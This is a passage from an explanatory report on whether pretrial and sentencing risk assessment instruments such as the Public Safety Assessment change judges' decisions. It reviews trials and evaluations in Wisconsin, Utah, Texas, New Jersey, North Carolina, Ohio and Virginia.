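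Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by using the random assignment, which should give the two groups about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges with the PSA give signature bonds to more of those people, they must demand unnecessary cash from fewer of them. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in total errors between the groups without knowing how many errors either contains.

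The calculation can be done with the interim counts for new criminal activity.

| Share of all defendants in the group | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The first row shows 1.1 percentage points fewer mistaken releases with the PSA, and the second implies 0.7 points fewer unnecessary demands for cash. Total errors were therefore nearly two points lower, but the margin of error is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve judges' decisions. A trial of this size could still have missed an improvement or deterioration large enough to matter.

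The results on replacing the judge are firmer. Following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have produced significantly more errors than judges made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The economists' simulation had predicted large gains from letting a formula decide, but it used a newer algorithm, different defendants and a cutoff chosen to produce those gains.

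A trial like this may also understate the effect of a score. Judges who see the PSA in half their cases may learn how it rates defendants and apply that to the other half, which would make the two groups more alike. Philadelphia avoided this problem by assigning judges, rather than cases, to the two groups. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses Dane County's data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examines how this could bias the estimated effect.

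In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The county made this change four years before the final report found that the PSA had made no measurable difference to jail time or crime.

### The same instrument in Utah

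Members of the same research group also tested the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They randomised whether the judge saw each defendant's PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,855 cases. Judges released about 24 percent of defendants without cash bail when they saw the PSA and about 18 percent when they did not. The margin of error on that difference is less than two percentage points either way.

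The frameworks in Utah and Dane County each recommended release without cash for roughly 65 percent of defendants. But judges in Dane County were already releasing 75 percent that way, compared with only 18 percent in Utah. So Utah's judges had a lot of room to become more lenient if they followed the advice, while Dane County's had more room to become harsher.

Nearly all of Utah's change came from the people the framework recommended for release. Judges released 28 percent of them without cash when they had the PSA, compared with 20 percent when they did not. They released about 15 percent of everyone else without cash, with or without the PSA. This is some evidence against the legitimation effect, since an unfavourable recommendation did not make judges noticeably harsher. But judges already required cash bail or refused release for about 85 percent of these people, so they had little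 room to become harsher.

The Utah figures record what judges ordered. They don't show how many people the PSA kept out of jail, because a defendant can stay in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold or an earlier case. About 16 percent of defendants without the PSA and 17 percent of those with it were rearrested within two years, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### A Texas county changes overnight

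On 14 January 2013, Travis County, which includes Austin, began scoring most people booked into its jail. It used a short Ohio instrument based on age, past missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing stability and drug use. A pretrial officer calculated the score, placed the defendant in a low, moderate or high category, and often made a recommendation. If the recommendation was for release, it went to the judge, who could ignore it.

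Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, estimated the policy's effect with a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one trend to cases before 14 January and another to cases after it, then measured the gap between the two on that date. People booked a few days apart should be much alike, so a sudden gap probably reflects the policy. Non-financial release rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted beyond two months.

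These percentages are relative to the earlier rates. From 2011 to 2015, about 35 percent of the county's defendants spent more than two days in jail before their cases ended, so an 8.5 percent fall means roughly three fewer detainees per 100 defendants. If the fall lasted only two months, the average over a full year would be roughly one fewer detainee per 200 defendants.

The initial effect is well supported. The county had not publicised the exact date, so people could hardly have timed their arrests around it, and the number of bookings did not jump that day. In a working paper with the same title, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) repeated their calculation for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had changed. The rise in non-financial release was larger than 98 percent of the resulting false effects, and the fall in detention was larger than about 96 percent. Poor defendants seemed to benefit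 most, as expected when courts stop asking for money, but the difference from other defendants could have been chance.

There was no sign of more violent crime by released defendants. Arrests for non-violent crime may have risen by about one percentage point, but that result appeared with only some estimation methods.

The 2018 abstract reported that adopting a score "leads to increased release on non-financial bond and decreased pretrial detention" but didn't mention that the effect faded. The paper itself described a return to the old rate of non-financial release after two months and warned in its conclusion that the effects might be short-lived. Someone who read only the abstract would have seen a much more optimistic result than the one the journal published seven years later. The listing on SSRN, a site where researchers post drafts, still carried the old abstract after a revision in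 May 2025.

The evidence that the effect faded is weaker than the evidence for the initial effect. The comparison on either side of 14 January is reliable because so little else changed within a few days. To estimate the score's effect in April or September, the researchers had to assume that nothing else had altered release rates in the meantime. Their design is therefore most reliable just after judges have been trained, when they are still paying attention to the new score and its effect is least typical.

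Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges lost interest once the training and novelty wore off. This is plausible, but they could not test it. Kentucky's judges also drifted back towards their old habits, but over years instead of weeks. A brief burst of enthusiasm is less likely to distort the final results of Dane County's trial, because they cover 30 months of cases.

### The pooled evidence

Viljoen and colleagues searched for all published and unpublished studies that compared people whose real cases were decided using a risk instrument with people whose cases were decided without one. They found 22 released by 2018, covering 1,444,499 adults and adolescents. Fourteen concerned detention before trial, five concerned sentences or placements after conviction, and three concerned release from custody. Fifteen reported less restrictive treatment after an instrument came into use, four had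 mixed results, two found no change and one found more detention.

Most of these studies were weak. Only the Philadelphia study was randomised, and 17 of the 22 compared a place before and after it adopted an instrument. Viljoen and colleagues rated 13 as having a serious risk of bias. Several of those came from a national programme to reduce youth detention, which introduced risk scores together with new alternatives to custody. In one Pennsylvania county, youth detention had been falling before it adopted its instrument.

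Viljoen and colleagues pooled the results of the thirteen studies that gave enough information. They used odds ratios, in which 1 means no change and numbers below 1 mean less confinement.

| Results pooled | Number of effects | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 21 | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| Excluding studies at serious risk of bias | 16 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 1.10 |
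| Pretrial detention | 8 | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Placement after conviction | 12 | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.26 |

The review describes an odds ratio of 0.63 as meaning that people assessed with an instrument were 63 percent as likely to be confined, but the ratio applies to the odds, which are the chance of confinement divided by the chance of avoiding it. If a county detains 40 percent of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would still bring a large fall, to about 30 percent, making people about three quarters as likely to be detained as before.

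Dropping the weakest studies changes the estimate slightly, from 0.63 to 0.70, but makes it much less certain. The remaining studies are compatible with anything from a very large fall in confinement to a small rise. They also vary so much that an average may not describe any particular place. Viljoen and colleagues rate the strength of the overall evidence that instruments reduce confinement as low.

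The pretrial result, which looks the strongest in the table, depends heavily on the weaker studies. Only three of its eight effects come from studies without a serious risk of bias, and none of those three studies found a lasting fall in the share of people detained before trial. In Stevenson's study of Kentucky, the gain in release did not last. In the Philadelphia trial, overall detention did not change. In a 1984 study of Washington, DC, unrestricted releases rose from 1 percent to 12 percent, but the overall release rate stayed the same.

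The results are more consistent for low-risk people than for high-risk people. Six studies reported results by risk level, and five of them found less confinement for people rated low risk. In a Canadian study, 51 percent of low-risk inmates moved to a halfway house when staff used an instrument, compared with 16 percent when they did not. For high-risk people, confinement rose in two studies, Kentucky's and one of young people in New York City, but it fell slightly in two others and did not change in another.

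An instrument's effect may also depend on how much confinement was used before it was adopted. One study in the review followed six juvenile probation sites after they adopted an instrument. Placements fell from 46 or 47 percent of young people to between 31 and 33 percent at sites with high initial rates, but rose from 8 to 21 percent at a site with a low one. Some of this could be chance, since unusually high and low rates tend to move back towards the average. But Viljoen and colleagues found the same pattern in later studies from other states, and it fits the contrast between Utah and Dane County.

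The review came too early to include the Dane County or Utah results. Lawson (2024), a review by researchers at UMass Chan Medical School, updated the earlier review's findings on race but not its pooled detention rates. It covered 21 articles available by July 2023 and found no strong evidence that instruments make racial disparities worse.

An instrument's early effect also doesn't determine how officials will use it later. Florida introduced one to help keep young people out of detention. After the widely reported case of an adolescent accused of murdering a British tourist, the courts broadened the criteria for detention and apparently adjusted the instrument to match. Two researchers who studied the reform concluded that the instrument had become an obstacle to reducing detention.

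## New Jersey and two counties that adopted the Public Safety Assessment

The trials in Wisconsin and Utah varied only whether the judge saw the PSA. New Jersey adopted the PSA on 1 January 2017 as part of a law that changed almost every step between arrest and trial. By June 2019 the number of people in its jails awaiting trial had fallen by 31 percent, but it is hard to tell how much of that fall came from the PSA and how much from the law's other changes.

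### The pieces of the package

*Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019), by Anderson, Redcross and colleagues at the non-profit research organisation MDRC, describes New Jersey's old and new pretrial systems. Under both, a police officer who charges someone can issue a summons, which lets the person go home with a court date, or ask a court official for a warrant. Before 2017, the official who issued a warrant usually set bail straight away from a statewide price list. People who could pay immediately were released from the police station. The rest went to jail and waited an average of 5.7 days for a first hearing, where judges rarely changed the bail amount.

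The law nearly abolished money bail. Judges set it as an initial condition of release only three times in 2017. This frees people who could not have paid, but people who could have paid can no longer do so to get out quickly, because everyone charged on a warrant must now go to jail and wait for a hearing. Ending money bail can increase the number of people booked into jail while reducing the number who stay there.

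New Jersey uses the PSA twice. An officer who wants a warrant, or is unsure whether to seek one, takes the person's fingerprints and receives a preliminary score. An officer who chooses a summons doesn't need a score. At first, the state attorney general's guidelines let officers seek a warrant if either of the two main scores was at least 4 out of 6. If the person goes to jail, court staff update the score and enter it into a decision framework, which recommends release on recognizance, one of four levels of monitoring, or no release. The charge can matter more than the score, so a person accused of murder or carjacking will almost always get a "no release" recommendation, even with the lowest possible score.

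Courts also gained the power to detain people without bail, which they could previously do only for certain serious charges. A prosecutor can now file a motion for detention, and the defendant usually stays in jail until a hearing about a week later. If the prosecutor doesn't file one, the judge must release the defendant. This part of the law could increase detention, since some of the people held would otherwise have paid bail, and a defendant can spend a week in jail even if the judge denies the motion.

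Pretrial monitoring gives judges an option between jail and unconditional release. It ranges from a monthly phone call to weekly contact plus a GPS device or home confinement. Judges could use it to release people they would otherwise have jailed, or impose it on people they would have released anyway.

Finally, the law set time limits. A jailed defendant must have a first hearing within 48 hours, and in 2017 the average wait was 1.2 days. Prosecutors have deadlines for indictment and trial, with an overall limit of two years. If they miss a deadline, the court must release the defendant. These limits can shrink the jail population without changing how many people enter it.

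The paperwork also changed. Police used to request a warrant by phone, but now they have to submit the complaint and score electronically, often after a supervisor or prosecutor has checked them. A summons takes less work, so officers might issue more summonses regardless of the scores.

### The first year

Anderson and colleagues used monthly data from January 2009 to June 2016 to predict what would have happened in 2017 without the reform, and compared the predictions with what happened. They had records of nearly 1.8 million arrests. They left out the second half of 2016, when some counties were piloting parts of the reform and staff across the state were training for it. Their estimates are for the reform as a whole, and depend on the assumption that earlier trends would have continued without it.

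In July 2017, police made 12.5 percent fewer arrests than predicted. Almost all of the decline was in arrests on minor charges, especially public-order offences such as loitering, and it began several months before the law took effect. Newark was also cutting back on stop-and-frisk searches at the time under an agreement with the federal government, but Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded Newark's county.

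Because the mix of cases had changed, they focused on people charged with indictable offences, roughly what other states call felonies. The number of these cases had stayed about the same.

| People charged with indictable offences, July 2017 | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Charged on a warrant | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| Booked into jail | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Held at least 3 days | 29.9% | 25.7% |
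| Held at least 10 days | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Held at least 30 days | 13.1% | 8.5% |

More people went to jail, but far fewer stayed there for long. Over the first ten months, 62.7 percent of people were released without conditions, compared with a predicted 53.5 percent. Most of those released this way had received a summons and never went before a judge for a release decision.

The evaluation also reports a 67 percent fall in the share of defendants detained while their cases were open, but this figure is less reliable than the drop of about a third in stays of 30 days or more. The 67 percent figure compares people still in jail after a detention hearing in 2017 with people who hadn't paid bail by their first hearing under the old system, some of whom would have paid later.

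Some of the early reductions in detention didn't last the year. In May 2017 the attorney general lowered the score at which police could seek a warrant from 4 to 3, and the courts added firearm offences and other charges to the list that triggers a "no release" recommendation. Police then sought more warrants. By December, the share of people held for at least three days was no longer significantly below the prediction, although the reductions in longer stays persisted. The PSA itself had not changed, and the timing suggests that the cutoff mattered, but violent charges also became slightly more common in the second half of the year.

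Law360, a legal news service, reported court figures showing that the court appearance rate fell from 92.7 percent in 2014 to 89.4 percent in 2017. The share of released defendants charged with a new indictable offence rose from 12.7 to 13.7 percent. These changes were modest, given that New Jersey had almost stopped using money bail.

### A fall that began early and partly reversed

New Jersey Courts' *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants* gives the number of people in jail awaiting trial. The New Jersey Judiciary gave legislators the number of people on pretrial monitoring in its answers to budget questions in 2026.

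| Year | In jail awaiting trial | On pretrial monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (31 December) | 9,235 | – |
| 2016 (31 December) | 7,271 | – |
| 2018 | 5,347 | 18,741 |
| 2019 | 4,997 | 19,479 |
| 2020 | 4,625 | 29,187 |
| 2021 | 6,264 | 38,516 |
| 2022 | 6,836 | 43,128 |
| 2023 | 6,768 | 46,201 |
| 2024 | 6,766 | 45,386 |
| 2025 | 6,661 | 45,794 |

From 2018 onwards, the jail figures are for 30 June.

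The jail population fell by 1,964 in 2016, before the law took effect, accounting for 46 percent of the total decline between the end of 2015 and June 2019. Some of the 2016 decline may have been an early effect of the reform, since judges and police knew it was coming and some counties had started pilots. But the law's formal rules can't explain a statewide decline that year, because they were not yet in force statewide.

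The apparent effect of the reforms depends heavily on the starting date. The foundation that developed the PSA, now called Arnold Ventures, says the reforms reduced the pretrial jail population by 20 percent between 2015 and 2022. But according to the courts' figures, the population had already fallen by 21 percent before the reforms took effect. At the end of October 2022 it was 7,275, almost the same as at the end of 2016.

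The increase after 2020 seems to have come mainly from longer stays. In a report covering 2022 to 2024, New Jersey Courts attribute these to the suspension of jury trials during the pandemic and a shortage of judges. Courts had resolved 78 percent of cases against people charged in 2017 by the following October, compared with 47 percent for people charged in 2023. Police charged about 40,300 people on warrants in 2017 and 25,500 in 2023, yet more people were in jail awaiting trial in June 2023 than in June 2017. (The 2023 warrant figure is somewhat too low because courts have since erased some records.) Courts had the PSA both while the jail population was falling and while it was rising.

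### Who decides on detention now

In the first half of 2025, police charged 42,120 people, 46 percent of them on warrants. Prosecutors filed 7,909 detention motions. Judges granted 3,880, denied 2,420, and never ruled on the rest, mostly because prosecutors withdrew them. In all of 2024, judges granted 7,832 of 15,925 motions, according to New Jersey Courts' *Detention Motions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*.

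The detained group made up 9.2 percent of everyone charged in early 2025. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the figure for the first ten months of 2017 was 3.7 percent. Most of the increase comes from a larger share of defendants being charged on warrants, because courts can detain only those defendants this way. Among them, detention rose only from roughly 16 percent to 20 percent. Some of that rise may reflect a difference in counting, since the courts' figures include people sent back to jail after an earlier release.

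Detention depends heavily on prosecutors, as two New Jersey counties show. Police charged 2,366 people in Atlantic County and 2,374 in Hudson County in the first half of 2025. Prosecutors sought to detain 80 percent of those charged on warrants in Atlantic and 23 percent in Hudson. Judges detained 374 people in Atlantic and 109 in Hudson. Both counties use the same instrument and framework, so the threefold difference in detention must come largely from something else, possibly including more serious charges in Atlantic.

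Legislators have since made the framework harsher for particular charges. Under a 2022 amendment, court staff must recommend against release for certain gun offences, and a 2023 amendment targeted some car thefts. The New Jersey Judiciary points out that a prosecutor must still file a motion for detention and a judge must still grant it, although summaries of these laws often describe them as requiring detention. In the year to June 2025, police brought 146 charges on warrants under the gun laws the courts examined, and judges detained the defendants facing about half of those charges. Another law, in force since January 2026, gives judges more than 48 hours to decide in some gun cases while they wait for ballistics results.

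According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2026), a bill introduced in the same month would go further by letting judges treat a "no release" recommendation as strong evidence against the usual presumption that a defendant should go free. This is close to the legitimation effect that critics describe, because the recommendation would itself become a legal reason to detain. But where the charge triggers the recommendation automatically, the defendant's risk score would have little to do with it.

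### How much credit the score deserves

The best evidence in the PSA's favour comes from police decisions about whom to charge on warrants. Anderson and colleagues calculated PSA scores for defendants in earlier years and found that the people charged on warrants in 2017 were a riskier group than predicted. About 48 percent scored as high risk and 22 percent as low risk, when the prediction for each was 34 percent. This shift is consistent with officers using the score to decide whom to send home. But it could also have happened without the score, because officers could see criminal records and the extra paperwork gave them a reason to save warrants for the people who worried them most.

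The evidence from the courtroom is weaker. Outcomes at first hearings matched the framework's recommendation in 63 percent of the indictable cases charged on warrants, were harsher in 24 percent, and were more lenient in 13 percent. The match rate doesn't measure the PSA's influence, because judges and prosecutors would have agreed with many of the recommendations without seeing them. In Dane County, which had a comparison group, seeing the PSA increased agreement by only about six percentage points. New Jersey had no comparison group because every court switched on the same day.

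The courts' own evidence that the PSA works is about how well it predicts. Among people released in 2023, 11 percent of those with the lowest score for new criminal activity faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 66 percent of those with the highest. The scores rank people usefully, but they would have done so equally well if judges had ignored them. The PSA's violence flag is less impressive, since only about 20 percent of the people it flagged faced a new violent charge.

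Several other parts of the package could have reduced time in jail without any score. Under the old system, someone who could not pay a few hundred dollars waited almost six days to see a judge. A hearing in 30 hours, with no bail to pay afterwards, would save that person several days in jail whatever instrument the court used. The evaluation can't separate these effects, and adding up separate estimates for each part might not work anyway. Prosecutors and judges may have accepted the end of money bail only because they gained the power to detain, and legislators may have accepted both only because a risk score seemed to make the decisions safer. In that case, the PSA would have helped reduce time in jail even if no judge ever changed a decision after reading it.

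### Mecklenburg County

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, offers a better chance to separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The county adopted the PSA in June 2014, while also retraining staff and revising its release policies. A defendant first sees a magistrate, who decides on release without the PSA. Only people who remain in jail go on to a judge, usually the next working day, and the judge receives the PSA report. If the score caused the change in release decisions, most of that change should have appeared at the judge's hearing.

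Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, a companion to MDRC's New Jersey study, found the reverse. They followed about 94,000 cases and used the trend before June 2014 to predict what would have happened afterwards. Magistrates became much more lenient, even though they did not see the scores. Six months after the change, 57 percent of defendants were still in custody after seeing a magistrate, compared with a predicted 73 percent.

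This made it harder to study the judges, because the mix of defendants who reached them had changed. Redcross and colleagues therefore looked at domestic violence cases, which magistrates generally cannot decide. Judges with the PSA set money bail in 51 percent of these cases, against a predicted 54 percent, and released 39 percent of defendants without money bail or supervision, against a predicted 36 percent. Those differences are small enough to be ordinary variation. Domestic violence cases are unusual, though, and the judges already had scores from a Virginia instrument that the county had used since 2011. The study therefore tests a switch between two instruments, and courts adopting their first might see a larger effect.

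Across all hearings, money bail was set in 40 percent of cases, compared with a predicted 51 percent. As in Kentucky, detention fell much less than money bail did. Most of the people whom magistrates newly released would otherwise have left jail within a day or two, either by paying bail or because a judge released them. The share held for more than 30 days was 5.8 percent, compared with a predicted 6.4 percent, and the average time in jail showed no detectable change. By 2017 the number of people in the county's jail awaiting trial was approaching its old level, even though police were making fewer arrests.

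Redcross and colleagues suggest that the PSA may still have mattered, because officials would be unlikely to risk releasing many more people without additional tools. But the magistrates did almost exactly that. Knowing that the county had a modern risk instrument may have made them feel safer, or the training may have been enough, and the data fit either explanation.

Arnold Ventures paid for both MDRC evaluations. MDRC's researchers are independent, and their Mecklenburg study found that most of the change happened before anyone saw the PSA, a result that a sponsor would be unlikely to choose. They also wrote in the same study that the county "achieved its goals". A reader who saw only that statement would probably give the PSA more credit than the analysis supports.

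### Lucas County

In Lucas County, Ohio, the PSA's sponsor announced success while a court filing showed a higher detention rate. Both could be accurate. Suppose a county used to release 15 of every 100 defendants without money bail, release 55 who paid, and jail 30. If it now releases 30 without money bail, releases 35 who pay, and jails 35, it has doubled non-financial release and also increased detention. The people who lose out are those who would have paid bail under the old system but now cannot buy their release.

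The PSA didn't necessarily cause the higher detention rate, for the same reason that it didn't necessarily cause the fall in New Jersey's jail population.

### Did supervision replace jail?

New Jersey placed large numbers of defendants on monitoring in 2017, which suggested net widening. Anderson and colleagues' figures cover all defendants, including those with minor charges, and allow a rough comparison with the old rules.

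| Outcome by the first hearing | 2009 to mid-2016 | January to October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | 66.4% | 76.7% |
| Released on recognizance by a court | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Released after paying bail | 16.1% | – |
| Released on monitoring | – | 11.9% |
| Still in jail | 11.3% | 8.7% |

The share of defendants released without conditions (the first two rows) rose from 71 percent to 79 percent. It should have fallen if monitoring had mainly reached people who would once have gone home freely. The group on monitoring was also smaller than the group that used to pay bail. Monitoring therefore seems to have mostly replaced bail that people could afford, rather than jail or unconditional release. Whether those defendants are better off depends on whether they would rather lose a few hundred dollars or report to an officer every week for months.

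Some net widening occurred. In up to about one in eight of the indictable cases charged on warrants, the framework recommended release on recognizance and the judge ordered monitoring instead. Part of the reason was that in 2017 judges could not attach an order such as "no contact with the victim" to a release on recognizance, so a judge who wanted one had to choose monitoring. The rule changed in 2018, but in the first half of 2025 courts still put 68 percent of people charged on warrants on monitoring and released only 9 percent on their own recognizance.

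Mecklenburg County's figures support the same conclusion. Supervised release rose to 6.3 percent of cases, compared with a predicted 3.7 percent, while release without supervision or money bail rose by almost ten percentage points. On balance, the newly supervised people must have come from those who would otherwise have faced money bail. But these are net changes, so some defendants could have moved from unsupervised release to supervision while others moved in the opposite direction.

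New Jersey's later growth in supervision is more troubling. The number of people on monitoring rose by 144 percent between 2018 and 2025, and there are now almost seven people on monitoring for each person in jail awaiting trial, up from between three and four. The number rose even though fewer defendants were eligible, about 38,000 in 2025 compared with an average of roughly 43,000 a year before the pandemic. People stay on monitoring longer because their cases take longer, and in 2023 the average case lasted 337 days. Court delays caused by Covid can't explain all of the growth, because the number on monitoring had already jumped from 19,479 in 2019 to 29,187 in January 2020, before the pandemic closed any courtrooms.

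Electronic monitoring remains uncommon. Courts assigned 3.8 percent of people charged on warrants in early 2025 to the level that includes GPS devices and home confinement. Ordinary reporting is the larger burden, and it has also strained the staff who run it, who each had about 115 defendants to monitor in January 2025. A rule adopted in September 2024 lets courts lighten the requirements for people who have complied, but it doesn't take anyone off monitoring, and the caseload has not fallen.

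## Virginia sentencing: one tool to divert, one to lengthen sentences

In 2001, Virginia added a risk instrument to its sentencing guidelines to keep higher-risk sex offenders in prison longer. It added another in 2002 to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Virginia changed little else about sentencing in those years, so researchers can attribute what followed to the instruments more confidently than they can in New Jersey. The tool for nonviolent offenders did not reduce incarceration. After Virginia adopted the sex offender tool, sentences rose for people convicted of sexual assault but fell for people convicted of rape.

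### The nonviolent score sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, legislators told the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to develop an instrument to identify the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders bound for prison, so that judges could punish them in other ways. The commission began testing a first version in six court circuits in December 1997 and introduced a revised one statewide on 1 July 2002.

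Virginia's sentencing guidelines are advisory. After a conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in worksheets that produce a recommended range, and a judge who goes outside the range must give a written reason. The risk instrument was an extra worksheet for people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison.

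The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Integration of Offender Recidivism Risk Assessment into Virginia Sentencing* (2008) reproduces the scoring sheet. Being under 30 added 13 points, lacking regular work added 9, and being male added 8. Larceny added 11 points, while drug offences and fraud each added 3. Five or more earlier stays in jail or prison added only 9. People who scored 35 or less got a recommendation for "alternative punishment".

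A 22-year-old man with no record and no regular job, convicted of larceny, would therefore score 41 and get no recommendation. A married 50-year-old woman with a steady job, convicted of fraud after an earlier felony conviction and five jail terms, would score 15 and get a recommendation.

In the commission's own sample, 12 percent of people at or below the cutoff had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 38 percent of those above it. The sheet predicted less well in use, with an AUC of 0.58 for people scored between 2003 and 2013, not much better than chance. That is partly because it covers only people convicted of similar, low-level crimes, who are hard to rank by risk. A machine-learning model with more information reached only 0.59.

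An "alternative punishment" for someone facing more than a year in prison could be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. For someone facing jail, it meant probation or another sentence without incarceration.

The recommendation also put little pressure on judges, because the ordinary guidelines range still applied and the commission counted a sentence that followed either one as compliant. A Virginia judge could therefore send a low scorer to prison without giving a reason, whereas a Kentucky judge who wanted money bail for a low-risk defendant had to give one, even if it was only two words long. By the commission's measure, judges complied in about 85 percent of the cases scored in the 2006 fiscal year.

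In 2003, legislators asked the commission whether it could safely recommend more people for diversion, and in July 2004 Virginia loosened the cutoff from 35 to 38. The commission expected this to add 511 recommendations a year and raise the reconviction rate among recommended people from 12.4 to 13.6 percent. The share of scored offenders who got a recommendation rose from 38 to 48 percent in a year.

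### A gap at the cutoff but no overall fall

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson, who had studied Kentucky's bail law, and the economist Jennifer Doleac examined Virginia's instruments. They first compared people who scored just below the nonviolent cutoff with people who scored just above it. The Travis County study used the same method, but its cutoff was a date instead of a score. Stevenson and Doleac found no sudden change at the cutoff in age, race, gender, offence or recent convictions. But those who just qualified for a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

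The 23 percent figure depends on how sentences are measured. Stevenson and Doleac used a formula that works like a logarithm but can handle sentences of zero, and it treats the step from a short sentence to none as very large. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) get almost the same result with that formula, 23.5 percent, in *Online Appendix*, the supplement to the later journal version. In months, the difference is 1.75 against an average sentence of 10.7, or about 16 percent, with a wide margin of error.

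Their second method, which Albright also used in Kentucky, was to compare eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after July 2002. They found no fall in incarceration among eligible defendants relative to the others.

The instrument's estimated effect on the chance of incarceration, given in the appendix, is a rise of 1.0 percentage point, plus or minus about 1.7 points, so a fall of more than about 0.7 points is unlikely. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac report that the raw incarceration rate among eligible offenders went from 81 percent to 82 percent, and the diversion rate from 34 percent to 33 percent. In the journal version of the paper, which has the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again reported no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety.

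Both results can be true because the first measures the gap between two groups, while the second measures the average across them. A hypothetical court used to incarcerate 80 percent of eligible defendants, and half of eligible defendants now get a recommendation for diversion. If judges incarcerate 77 percent of the people with a recommendation and 83 percent of the people without one, the gap is six points and the overall rate is still 80 percent. If judges had instead incarcerated 74 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, the comparison at the cutoff would show the same six-point gap, but the overall rate would have fallen to 77 percent.

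Stevenson and Doleac conclude that Virginia resembled the first case and that judges responded as much to a missing recommendation as to a recommendation. They tested this away from the cutoff by estimating scores for people sentenced before the instrument existed. After Virginia adopted it, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest estimated scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

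The form may have encouraged this. The commission instructed officers to tick "Do NOT Recommend for Alternative Punishment" on its sheet for anyone above the cutoff. The guidelines for these defendants had not changed, but a judge who had been considering probation now had an official form advising against it. This looks like the legitimation effect, although judges may instead have learned which defendants were riskier.

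### What full compliance would have done

Judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44 percent of the cases that had one. In a simulation in the appendix to the journal version, always following it would have reduced incarceration by 19 percentage points if every recommended defendant had avoided both jail and prison, or by 7 points if those facing prison had instead served a year in jail. Like Kentucky's, the cutoff was therefore lenient enough to reduce incarceration substantially had judges followed the recommendations.

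Concentrating prison terms on higher scorers did not detectably reduce crime. The 2019 paper found that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. In the appendix to the journal version, the rise is 0.8 points and no longer statistically significant.

One likely reason is that judges didn't want to lock up young people. Youth added more points than almost anything else on the sheet, because young people reoffend more. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and judges were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The instrument still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the simulations, full compliance would have raised it by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on what diversion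 meant.

This matters for the optimists' case more generally, because the economists' bail simulation counted it as a mistake when a judge released a risky defendant and jailed a safer one. If the risky defendant is 19 and the safer one is 45, the judge may have known the risks and decided the younger one deserved another chance. Some of the gains in such simulations would then come from overruling judges' values instead of correcting their predictions. This argument is weaker for bail, where judges aren't supposed to decide what anyone deserves.

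Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide. But in the half of courts where the recommendation made the most difference, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants.

### How judges use the scores

Judges seemed to use the instrument less over time, as they had in Kentucky, but they did not stop using it. Garrett and Monahan (2019), in *Assessing Risk*, examined 7,416 people officers scored in fiscal year 2016. Forty-six percent were low risk, and judges gave 42 percent of those people an alternative sentence. Judges also gave alternative sentences to 941 higher-risk people, or 23 percent of that group.

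These figures imply that judges diverted about 32 percent of everyone scored, compared with a diversion rate of 34 percent before the state adopted the instrument. The comparison is rough because the mix of cases may have changed, but it gives no sign that the instrument increased diversion after a delay. Nearly half of the people diverted in 2016 still went to a local jail, for less time than they would have spent in prison.

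One judge diverted 7 percent of low-risk offenders, while another diverted 85 percent. Judges with few cases can have extreme rates by chance, but diversion rates still ranged from 22 to 67 percent across court circuits with at least 40 eligible defendants.

Garrett and Monahan asked judges why, and 85 replied, slightly over half of those surveyed. Most said that judges should consider risk and that they usually looked at the score. But 70 percent called local treatment programmes less than adequate, and another 5 percent said there were virtually none. A recommendation for treatment is little use where none is available. About one judge in eight disliked the instrument or preferred to rely on personal judgment. One judge paid little attention to the worksheets and likened using them to going to psychics.

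The complaint about treatment has some support in the sentencing records. In the circuits with the most mental health and drug services, judges gave sentences without jail to 71 percent of the low-risk offenders in the analysis, compared with 44 percent in the circuits with the fewest. Better-funded areas may also have more lenient judges or voters, so services may not explain the whole difference. Stevenson and Doleac note in their 2018 brief that diversion was low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties.

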